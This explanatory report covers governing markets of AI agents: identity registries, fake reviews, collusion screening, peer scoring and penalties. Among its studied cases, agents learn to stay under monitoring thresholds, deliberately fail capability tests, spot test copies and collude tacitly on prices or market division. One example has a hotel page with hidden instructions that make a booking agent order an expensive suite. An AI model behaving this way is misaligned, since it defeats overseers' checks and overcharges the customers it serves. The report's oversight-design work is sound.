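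The result does not require the authority to be a government, or even to know that it is acting as an authority. Douceur pointed out that some networks identified computers by their internet addresses, and so implicitly relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. He did not explain how an authority would make sure that each applicant gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this takes a manual or in-person check in practice, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

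Some systems avoid the problem by making the number of identities irrelevant. As *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) explains, Bitcoin gives participants influence over its ledger in proportion to their computing power, so they gain nothing by creating a thousand identities. This works for agreeing on a list of payments, but it doesn't help a traveller's agent find out whether a particular booking agent cheated someone last month.

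### A central directory of agents and owners

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose an explicit authority. Their design works roughly as follows:

1. Before an agent may enter the market, its owner proves their legal identity.
2. The agent receives a unique cryptographic identifier, such as a public key, which a central, tamper-proof directory records together with the owner.
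3. The owner registers the agent for particular roles, such as data analyst, and these determine which tools and databases it can use. Its reputation attaches to the same identifier.
4. If the agent helps to create other agents, the link to a legal owner extends to them.
5. If the agent breaches trust, the market can quickly revoke its credentials, freeze any bond and flag its past transactions for investigation.

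The booking firm could still replace its dishonest agent, but anyone who looked up the new one would find the same firm behind it. A determined cheat would have to set up a new company, which is slower and more expensive than generating a key. The directory could make this harder by recording the people who control each company.

Tomašev and colleagues give no procedure for agents that create other agents. The parent agent could sign each new agent's key, which would let an investigator trace the signatures back to a person or firm.

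Checking legal identities takes time and keeps some participants out. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before an agent can trade in conventional finance, somebody has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable for the agent's actions. Gong therefore expects early experiments to take place mainly in decentralised finance, where software can already trade through blockchain accounts without these steps. A strict directory could similarly drive agents towards markets without one.

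Using legal names also reduces privacy. Friedman and Resnick noted that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity. The same concern applies to agents that seek medical or legal advice for their principals, particularly if one directory can connect all their dealings.

### ERC-8004, a registry without a gatekeeper

The best-documented alternative is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers maintain together. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without existing trust. The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

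The standard separates three jobs, one of which is registering identities. To register an agent, its owner pays a small network fee and receives a numbered token. The token can point to a file that describes the agent, its services and the other blockchains on which it has registered. Nobody checks who the owner is. The owner can also sell the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation without having earned it.

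The reputation registry stores feedback. A customer submits a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". Customers can withdraw feedback, but the original stays visible. In the August 2025 draft, customers needed an agent's authorisation to leave feedback on it. The deployed version accepts feedback from any account except those of the agent's owner and operators.

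The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job and forfeit its own money if it reports falsely, or it might supply a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the promised program. De Rossi and colleagues wanted riskier tasks to get stronger checks, so that diagnosing a disease would be checked more strictly than ordering a pizza.

*ERC-8004* still has something like a centre, since everyone on a given blockchain consults the same list of agents. De Rossi and colleagues describe the starting point for searching it as "logically centralized". But nobody vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant, which Douceur's authority has to do. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected even to the shared list, because it would force every agent to use a single method of identification.

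### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and piece of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers also downloaded the files linked in these entries and collected data on related payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The sample contained 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

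| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback except from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

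*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the total number of registered agents had passed 550,000 by October. Most were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no file, and the top 1 per cent of accounts owned 58.5 per cent of the agents. Some of this is innocent, since certain platforms register identities in bulk and then distribute them to users, but the number of registrations is still a poor measure of the number of working agents.

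To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, and flagged groups with a common source. A common source suggests a common owner but does not prove it, because strangers can also get their first funds from the same place. Other evidence also suggests coordination. Large groups of linked accounts worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with identical labels. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that x402 payments there require.

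The feedback was also very easy to manipulate. One top rating, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts almost any number, so one extreme score can ruin an agent's average. The most reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

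Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with the median, requiring proof of payment, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source. A median would stop a single absurd score from distorting an agent's rating. It would do less against fake reviewers, since rated agents had only two to seven ratings on average and a few fake ones would form a majority. Proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but an owner who hires their own agent gets most of the money back. The limit on linked accounts would do the most against fake reviews, though someone has to maintain the rule for deciding which accounts belong together.

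These were young markets with little money in them. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it. The researchers did not investigate whether false reviews had caused anyone a loss. The study is strong evidence against combining open registration with unverified feedback, but it did not test the full design, because the validation registry, which De Rossi and colleagues intended for high-stakes work, had not opened on any of the three blockchains.

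### When a good name is worth keeping

Honest reviews would not be enough if an agent could earn more by abandoning its good reputation than by keeping it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. In each period an agent handles a volume of business v, which increases with its reputation. It can serve its customers and earn a fee f on each unit, or it can steal a share θ of the volume, pay κ to establish a new identity and start again with a small volume v₀. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is today's value of one unit of income in the next period.

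The condition is simplest if reputations change very slowly, agents post no bond, and the new identity has too little business to be worth stealing. An honest agent then earns fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β) today. Cheating once and behaving honestly afterwards pays better if

θv − κ + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues use baseline values of θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01, on a scale where the maximum volume is 1. With β = 0.9, honesty is worth 0.6v to an agent with volume v and cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.0446, so cheating is worth more when v exceeds about 0.446. An agent with a volume of 0.3 would get 0.18 from honesty and 0.165 from cheating, while one at the maximum volume would get 0.60 and 0.655.

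In this case a better reputation makes an agent more dangerous, because customers trust it with more money. This happens whenever θ > f/(1 − β), that is, when the agent can steal more from a unit of business than all the future fees on that unit are worth. If β rises to 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v and the agent never gains by cheating.

The model also gives a rough idea of how far a legal-owner rule has to raise the cost of a new identity. With β at 0.9, raising it from 0.05 to just over 0.105 would deter even the largest agent. Fake reviews weaken deterrence because they let a new identity start with more business, and the combination of cheap identities and cheap fake reviews is much worse than either alone. If fake reviews immediately give a new identity half the maximum volume, an agent that cheats and renames itself in every period makes 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.30 each time, while an honest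 agent with a perfect record makes 0.06.

Gatta and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not measure them in a real market. They also assume that an agent that cheats always loses its reputation. If customers often fail to notice the cheating, the temptation to cheat is greater than the condition implies.

### What newcomers have to pay

Where participants can easily change names, buyers have good reason to distrust every newcomer. Friedman and Resnick found that this distrust can help sustain cooperation. In their model, players meet at random and decide whether to cooperate. Two cooperators gain 1 each, a player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheats gain nothing. If nobody can change names, everyone can always cooperate, because a cheat's next partner will punish it. If players can change names freely, cooperation can survive as long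 as established players treat newcomers badly for a while, since a cheat who took a new name would face that treatment again.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than distrusting newcomers until they have a record. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A new booking firm might have to work at a loss until its agent had a record, which would benefit established firms. An entry fee would remove the need to distrust newcomers, but it would keep out people who expected to gain less than the fee.

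Certification at entry lets a newcomer show its quality without a record. Tomašev and colleagues recommend it because safety checks take time and computing power, which makes safe agents cost more to run. Suppose half of the agents are safe, and buyers value a safe agent's service at 20 and an unsafe agent's at 8. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average of 14. Safe agents that cost 15 to run then lose 1 on every job and leave the market, which economists call adverse selection. Once buyers realise that only unsafe agents remain, they pay 8.

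A safe agent with a certificate that buyers trust can charge 20 again. It will return to the market if the certificate costs less than 5 per job, the difference between that price and its running cost. Unsafe agents will also want the certificate, since it could raise their price from 8 to as much as 20, so the examiner has to be good at rejecting them. If the certificate costs 2, a safe agent needs a price of at least 17, which buyers will pay only if no more than a quarter of the certified agents are unsafe.

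A certificate can also become outdated. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that the language model behind an agent is not part of its registered identity, although changing the model can change how the agent behaves. The owner of a certified agent could replace its model and keep its name, reviews and certificate. Tomašev and colleagues want examiners to recertify agents periodically as tests improve, but a market would also need to require recertification after any major change to an agent.

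The issuer's incentives affect which agents get certificates. A market operator that earns a commission on every trade has a reason to admit doubtful agents. A government office has no such reason, but it may be slow, and it could refuse certificates to firms it dislikes. Private examiners can compete on speed and price, but if the agents' owners pay them, they can also compete by failing fewer applicants. Buyers could give less weight to a lax examiner's certificates if they knew how often the agents it approved caused harm, but somebody would have to collect records of that harm across the market.

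### Designs that ask less of a centre

A market could accept certificates of identity from several accredited issuers. The centre would then only have to decide who qualifies as an issuer, and no single office could shut a firm out. However, an owner could obtain a separate identity from each issuer. If there were five issuers and they did not compare records, an owner banned under one identity would have four left. That is far better than an unlimited supply, but limiting each owner to one identity would require a shared list of applicants, which is close to a central directory. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes schemes in which several parties use cryptography to certify a newcomer together. These schemes spread the power to admit newcomers but depend on the certifying parties being honest.

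Other designs limit what the market learns about an owner. Friedman and Resnick proposed a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A provider checks each applicant's identity and issues one identifier per person for each market, without revealing the person's name. An expelled cheat cannot return, and honest owners stay anonymous. However, the provider still has to check every applicant, and the design is better at keeping cheats out than at compensating their victims, who cannot sue an owner whose name nobody can find.

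Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to show that it had passed a security check and receive a risk score from 0 to 100 without publishing sensitive data. Buyers would still have to trust whoever designed the check and the score.

A "pseudonym party" can replace the provider's paperwork with a physical gathering. *Identity Amortization* (2026) lists it as one way to tie identities to people who are physically present. If all the gatherings happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, so each person leaves with one credential. This meets two of Douceur's conditions, because everyone has exactly one body and the checks are simultaneous. Somebody still has to organise the gatherings honestly, and the method identifies people, whereas many agents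 belong to companies.

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) splits each agent's record between central servers and a blockchain. The servers hold the detailed, frequently changing information, such as the agent's services and reputation. The blockchain holds short cryptographic fingerprints of that information, along with proofs that the agent passed tests of its claimed abilities. If the operator secretly altered a record, the mismatch with its fingerprint would reveal the change. However, the operator could still refuse to list an agent or record something false in the first place.

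The AgentValve design of Zhang and colleagues tolerates fake identities but limits how much they can steal. Each agent states how much it will risk on certain others. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of agents from the buyer to the seller has enough unused trust. Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a cheat's identities through only two links, each worth 10. Even if the cheat creates thousands more identities that vouch for one another, honest buyers can never have more than 20 at risk. In tests on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, potential losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

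A dishonest buyer could try to use up the trust between honest agents by making false complaints. Zhang and colleagues limit this by requiring the buyer to pay honest sellers before it gains access to their connections. The buyer can then do damage worth at most a fixed multiple of what it has paid.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants alike, although some formulas that favour particular participants can. AgentValve therefore starts with a set of agents, called TrustRoots, that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A new seller can pay a TrustRoot for its first connection, so whoever chooses the TrustRoots has considerable influence over who can enter the market.

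## Monitoring trades and detecting collusion

A registry can show which firm owns a booking agent, but not what the agent charges other customers, whom it hires, or whether it raises its prices on the same days as its rivals. The traveller in the Lisbon example sees only her own trade, and each firm sees only its own customers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that interactions between agents can cause failures that fall outside any single organisation's controls. A company that runs every agent in a system can read all their records, but when several companies deploy agents in a shared market, somebody has to bring the records together before anyone can read them all.

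### What an overseer can see

Some harms can be understood only by looking at the whole chain of agents involved. Suppose the traveller gets a bill for a suite. Her agent hired a booking agent, which hired a search agent, which had read a hotel page with hidden instructions to book the most expensive room. She knows only the price, and the booking firm knows only that it ordered what the search agent recommended. An overseer with records from all three agents could trace the order back to the page.

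Monitors can also learn from who trades with whom. Tomašev and colleagues recommend looking for circular payments, which may mean an owner is passing the same money among its own agents to create a false trading record. They would also look for agents on which many others depend, such as a payment agent that most booking firms use, and for clusters of supposed rivals that fix prices. Their most speculative target is an "intelligence core", a stable group of agents that communicate heavily and could be the start of a patchwork AGI. They give no threshold for recognising one, and a busy supply chain might look much the same.

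Measuring concentration requires figures from the whole market. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n firms of equal size. If five booking agents each have a fifth of the market, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If three of them secretly belong to one owner, the true shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the index is 0.44. A customer comparing all five quotes couldn't tell that three of the agents share an owner, but the overseer could if the registry lists the real owners.

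Tomašev and colleagues want markets to keep such records in an append-only ledger, which lets participants add entries but not change old ones. Such a ledger typically relies on cryptographic fingerprints, which the TessIndex design also uses to reveal altered records:

1. A program calculates the fingerprint of the first entry.
2. The second entry includes the first entry's fingerprint, so its own fingerprint depends on both texts.
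3. Every later entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it.

If someone later alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41. To hide this, a forger would have to recalculate every later entry, and an outsider who had saved a recent fingerprint could still expose the change.

Fingerprints cannot make an agent record a trade honestly, or at all, so an overseer also has to compare the two sides' accounts. Prices alone would not explain the suite either, so Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs to include the agents' prompts, their use of software tools and the state of their surroundings.

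### Screening for collusion

Competition authorities already search trading data for signs of collusion. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), electricity regulators look for unusually similar prices and for generators that hold back capacity at the same time. Procurement authorities look for bidders that seem to take turns winning. A suspicious pattern leads to a closer audit but does not count as proof.

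A screen for agent markets can be quite simple. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built one for an experiment on penalties, in which firms' agents chose how much of two products to make. It had four warning signs:

- several firms change their output sharply in the same direction in the same round;
- the firms' outputs stay unusually close together for several rounds;
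- one firm dominates the sales of a product;
- each firm specialises in one product and leaves the other to its rival.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare, and accepted that the screen would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

These patterns can have innocent causes. A rise in hotels' costs pushes up every agent's price at once. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same choices without colluding, like the simulated commuters who all crowded onto one road. Idowu and colleagues say it is hard to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation with current detection methods, which they call the boundary problem.

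Publishing the trading record could make collusion easier. Cartel members need to know whether a partner has secretly cut its price, and a public ledger would show them immediately. When bids are sealed, a member can undercut the others and win the contract before they find out. Idowu and colleagues cite a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises that they had not committed to. An overseer could similarly monitor current prices but release them to traders only after a delay, although competitors could still get quotes by posing as customers.

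### High prices with and without a cartel

Research on collusion between pricing programs predates language-model agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated competing programs that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found high prices among language-model agents. The researchers inferred that the agents punished rivals partly from a correlation between each firm's price and its rival's previous price, and partly from what the agents wrote.

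A high price does not prove that a cartel exists, because agents may also charge too much when they misread the market or follow a fixed habit. Each member of a cartel could win customers by undercutting the others, so the cartel lasts only if the others respond with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. A correlation between firms' price cuts is still weak evidence of a cartel, because a firm that cares only about its current profit will also partly match a rival's cut.

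In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test directly for punishment. They copy a simulated market mid-run, including every agent's history and the random numbers that will influence its next answers. In the copy, they force one agent to change its price for a single period, usually by cutting it 10 per cent, and then let both versions continue. Because the versions differ only in this forced change, any difference in the rival's later prices is a response to it.

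For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. A firm that only maximised its current profit would have a response between 0.29 and 0.44. Tran and Yu conclude that an agent enforces a cartel if its response is above that range and the cut is unprofitable. The method worked on programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which had a response of 1.3 and made the cut unprofitable.

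Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the agent's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run against each kind of rival.

| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly | 1.17 | 1.16 |
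| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Share of a 10% cut that the other firm followed | None | All |
| Gain from the cut, as a share of one period's competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The two cartels would look identical to a regulator who checked only prices and profits. But the agent trained against the copying rival had learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, without learning to punish cuts by others. A firm that undercut the pair would have profited, so a new competitor might be enough to bring prices down. The agent trained against the cheating rival had learned to match every cut, so it would probably have retaliated against a new competitor. Customers overpay in both markets, so an overseer may want to act in both, but the remedy should differ.

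Even the genuine enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable despite the punishment. Among nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but did not retaliate. The correlation that Fish and colleagues had used also appeared in an agent that had no reason to avoid future punishment, because it was instructed to consider only the current period.

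Most of these models were small, and all were weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results do not show how often today's agents would form cartels. The method should still work with better models, but it requires much more from firms than a price log. The overseer must be able to copy the market, so firms must hand over working copies of their agents or let it test them in a replica. Tests are also harder to run and less precise when another company hosts the model. Before any forced cut, copies that used OpenAI's service gave the same answer in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls, compared with 94 to 98 per cent on the researchers' own system.

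### Hidden triggers and published rules

If agents know that an overseer investigates any agent that sends more than 100 requests a minute, they can learn to send 99. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, so they propose continually changing the triggers for investigation and hiding them from participants, much as a financial auditor does not announce which invoices she will check. They would also keep details of how the monitoring system works secret.

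By contrast, the enforcer designed by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publishes its complete rulebook before trading begins, including the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. Its log links every action to a fingerprint of that rulebook. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that publication lets agents, their operators and auditors know every possible consequence in advance. A regulator can also inspect the rules without access to any firm's proprietary agent.

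Secrecy makes an enforcer harder to hold to account. A firm suspended under a hidden trigger cannot check whether the enforcer treated rivals the same way, and a captured enforcer could invent the trigger afterwards. Honest agents may also avoid legitimate conduct, such as matching a rival's discount, because they do not know what will look suspicious. A fixed trigger will not stay secret anyway if owners can easily discard identities. If there are 100 possible levels, an owner can find the trigger in seven tests, because each test halves the remaining range. The enforcer would have to change the trigger faster than owners can run these tests.

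Publishing the rules, on the other hand, makes them easier to evade. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concede that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and suggest searching for loopholes and publishing corrections. Their experiment was also a weak test of full disclosure, because the sample notices to agents list the kinds of conduct under observation, such as "synchronised changes", but not the thresholds for opening a case.

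An enforcer could combine the two approaches by publishing the forbidden conduct, the penalties and the appeals process, while keeping the numerical triggers temporarily secret. Before each month began, it would record in the ledger a cryptographic hash of that month's triggers and a long random number, included to prevent guessing. At the end of the month, it would reveal the triggers and the random number, and choose new triggers for the next month. Anyone could then check that the enforcer had not changed the old triggers to catch one firm or spare another.

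Some tests are hard to evade even when everyone knows how they work. An agent can pass Tran and Yu's test by not punishing price cuts, but then it no longer enforces a cartel. A colluding agent could still evade the test by punishing only large or repeated cuts, or by recognising when it is in a copy. An overseer could therefore explain the test publicly but vary the size and timing of the forced cuts.

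### Learning from agents that nobody can inspect

An overseer may need to know what an agent can do, as well as what monitoring shows it has done. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to choose rewards and permissions when an agent's preferences and abilities are both unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, a strong negotiator can deliberately fail a negotiation test that a weak one could not pass.

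Agents can fail tests on purpose, which limits how an overseer can use the results. Suppose it wants to let simple booking agents spend up to 800 euros but hold more capable ones to 600, because the capable ones tend to overspend. A capable agent that wanted the higher limit would fail the test. Spending limits can therefore only stay the same or rise with demonstrated ability. In the model, if more capable agents are better aligned with the overseer's aims, testing works as well as knowing each agent's abilities and preferences. If they are worse aligned, testing works no better than setting a single limit for everyone.

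When two agents have related information, the overseer can learn more by scoring each agent's report against the other's, a method known as peer scoring. The following example adapts one from Bergemann and colleagues to the Lisbon booking. Two agents separately check a hotel's offer, which is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. If it is genuine, both find it sound. If it is fraudulent, one agent, chosen at random, finds a warning sign and the other finds nothing wrong. Both agents want the booking to go ahead either way.

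An agent that finds the offer sound should expect the other to agree with probability 2/3. Both find it sound half the time, and this agent alone finds it sound another quarter of the time, so the probability is 1/2 divided by 3/4. An agent that finds a warning sign can be certain that the other found the offer sound. The overseer takes the probabilities that fit an agent's report and calculates

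score = 2 × (probability of what the other agent reported) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

For a report of "sound", the sum of the squares is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. For a report of "warning", it is 1. The scores are therefore:

| Agent's own report | Other agent reports "sound" | Other agent reports "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Warning" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found a warning sign scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that found the offer sound can expect 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for saying so, and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for inventing a warning. Honesty therefore earns 2/9 more in both cases. Without having to check the hotel itself, the overseer approves the booking only if both reports are "sound" and adjusts the rewards to cancel whatever the agents would gain from the booking.

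The method requires the overseer to know what each kind of agent believes about the other, and such precise probabilities are rarely available in real fraud cases. It also relies on rewards that cost nothing, as in training, where a developer can give an agent any reward because it is only a number. A market's overseer would have to pay and charge the agents' owners real money.

Agents could also collude. Honest agents average 2/3 each in this example, but if both always reported "sound" they would get 7/9 each, and every fraudulent offer would go through. Either could then do better by switching to "warning", so the collusion would last only if they could punish each other for switching, as in a price cartel. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work. Until someone solves this problem, peer scoring is safest between agents that deal with each other too rarely to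 retaliate.

### When firms cannot share full logs

A complete central log would make most of this monitoring easier, but it would contain much that people need to keep private. The traveller's prompt includes her limit of 900 euros, which she would not want the hotel to see. A booking firm's prompts may reveal its bargaining strategy and the discounts it gets from suppliers. Entries that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a burglar could learn the dates of a trip from a hotel reservation and the address of the empty house from a grocery order.

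A single log of everything is also an attractive target, because a thief would need to break into only one system. A dishonest overseer could sell what it read or trade on it. Strict rules about who may read the log would reduce these risks, but the log would be just as valuable to anyone who got past them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that legal and privacy constraints also limit central logging when agents work across organisations.

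Firms could instead keep their own logs and post only the fingerprints to a shared ledger. If a dispute arose, an investigator could demand particular entries and check that nobody had altered them. That would be enough to trace the order for the suite if each firm produced its part of the chain. It would not help investigators find a cartel that nobody suspected, because they could not read prices from the fingerprints.

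Screening for cartels requires less information than tracing an order. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' four warning signs rely only on market outcomes, so firms could report prices, quantities and owners while keeping their prompts private. If a pattern looked suspicious, the overseer could demand full records from the few firms involved. The overseer would need to penalise missing entries, because otherwise a guilty firm could claim to have lost them.

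Insiders can supply evidence that is missing from logs. Many competition authorities grant immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first agent that breaks from a collusive pattern and hands over its records. This could work against agents that had agreed to fix prices, but agents that overcharge out of habit, like some of those in Tran and Yu's study, would have no agreement to confess.

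## Penalties imposed by a central enforcer

Catching a dishonest booking agent achieves little if cheating still pays on average. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money otherwise. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, and the enforcer penalises it with probability p. If the penalty costs the offender S, the offence is worth g − pS on average, so it does not pay as long as

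pS ≥ g.

If an agent can gain 100 euros by sending a false confirmation and has a one in four chance of being penalised, the penalty must be at least 100/0.25 = 400 euros to deter it. This includes the 100 euros if the enforcer takes them back. If the agent can lose no more than a bond of 250 euros, a larger fine has no effect, and the enforcer has to raise the probability of a penalty to 100/250 = 0.4.

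Detection costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker showed that if offenders cared only about the average result, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. This works badly when owners can abandon a firm and leave the fine unpaid. If the chance of a penalty is one in a thousand, deterring a gain of 100 euros takes a fine of 100,000 euros, and a small booking firm would go bankrupt before paying it.

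The gain and the probability also have to cover the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who apply the condition to cartels, compare the gain from one round of collusion with the probability of a penalty within a "monitoring window", which may last many rounds. Suppose collusion earns 100 a round, and the enforcer has a one in four chance of penalising it during a ten-round window. The cartel earns 1,000 in that time, so the penalty has to be at least 4,000 to deter it. A penalty of 400, calculated from the gain in a single round, would leave the cartel 900 ahead on average.

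Penalties work better if they grow with the harm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price that an established cartel ends up charging, because the cartel pays the same fine however much its customers overpay. Damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price.

### The governance graph

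Pierucci and colleagues want a program to apply such penalties according to a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. Each rule specifies who must obey it, what they must or must not do, in what circumstances, and what happens if they break it. Without a stated consequence, a rule depends on the agent's willingness to follow it.

Two programs do the enforcing. The Oracle looks for the suspicious patterns described in the last section, and the Controller changes an agent's standing. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a round went as follows:

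1. Each firm's agent received a notice of its own standing, its rival's standing and how to recover.
2. The agents chose how much to produce.
3. The Oracle compared the market's history with fixed thresholds and opened a case if the firms crossed them.
4. A published procedure selected a response, such as moving a firm from a warning to a fine.
5. The Controller checked that the rulebook allowed this move from the firm's present standing and that any waiting period had passed. It then carried out the move and logged it.

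The Controller had no discretion to invent a penalty. It could use only the steps on this ladder:

| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice, with no charge | Lapses after a set time |
| Fined | 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and at least 200 dollars | Clean conduct or credits |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Lapses after a set time |

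A firm that went two rounds in a row without a violation earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level. It could not lower its fine this way while the market remained too concentrated. The chance to reduce a fine gives a penalised firm a reason to change its conduct instead of hiding it.

A simpler ladder would have only two standings, active and suspended. Pierucci and colleagues point out that it might then treat a minor pricing anomaly the same way as systematic manipulation. Cautious firms might stop competing hard, while aggressive ones might accept an occasional suspension as a normal part of business. Extra steps allow finer distinctions, but they also make the rules harder to understand and leave more room for loopholes.

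Pierucci and colleagues overstate how much checking this approach avoids. They say a rulebook needs checking only once, whereas ruling out bad combinations among 1,000 agents would require examining 499,500 pairs. But the rulebook's penalties must exceed the gains from cheating, and those gains change whenever agents handle larger sums or find a new trick, so the penalties need checking again. Pierucci and colleagues also assume in their mathematical argument that every offence brings a penalty, and the argument covers only agents that break the rules alone, not members of a cartel, who break them together.

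### Two firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the design on a form of collusion among language-model agents that Lin, Ojha and colleagues reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Two firms sell the same two goods and compete by choosing quantities, a set-up known as Cournot competition. The price of each good is 100 dollars minus half the total quantity on sale. In the main version, one firm makes the first good for 40 dollars a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Neither firm can make more than 100 units a round.

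If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, both make both goods. They can earn more if each keeps to its cheaper good and leaves the other alone, which lawyers call market division. The game's equations give these results for each firm:

| | Competition | Most profitable division |
|---|---|---|
| Units of its cheaper good | 46.7 | 60 |
| Units of its dearer good | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each good | 63.33 dollars | 70 dollars |
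| Profit per round | 1,444 dollars | 1,800 dollars |

Lin and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them that the market would run for 50 rounds. The agents could not communicate, but they saw past prices and sales and wrote notes for their own later use. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one good completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level. Many of the six models tested divided the market, though only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers.

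The firms in such runs did not re-enter a market they had left, even though re-entry would have been profitable in the short term. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation. That is plausible, but nobody checked it by forcing a firm back into the abandoned market, in a test like Tran and Yu's.

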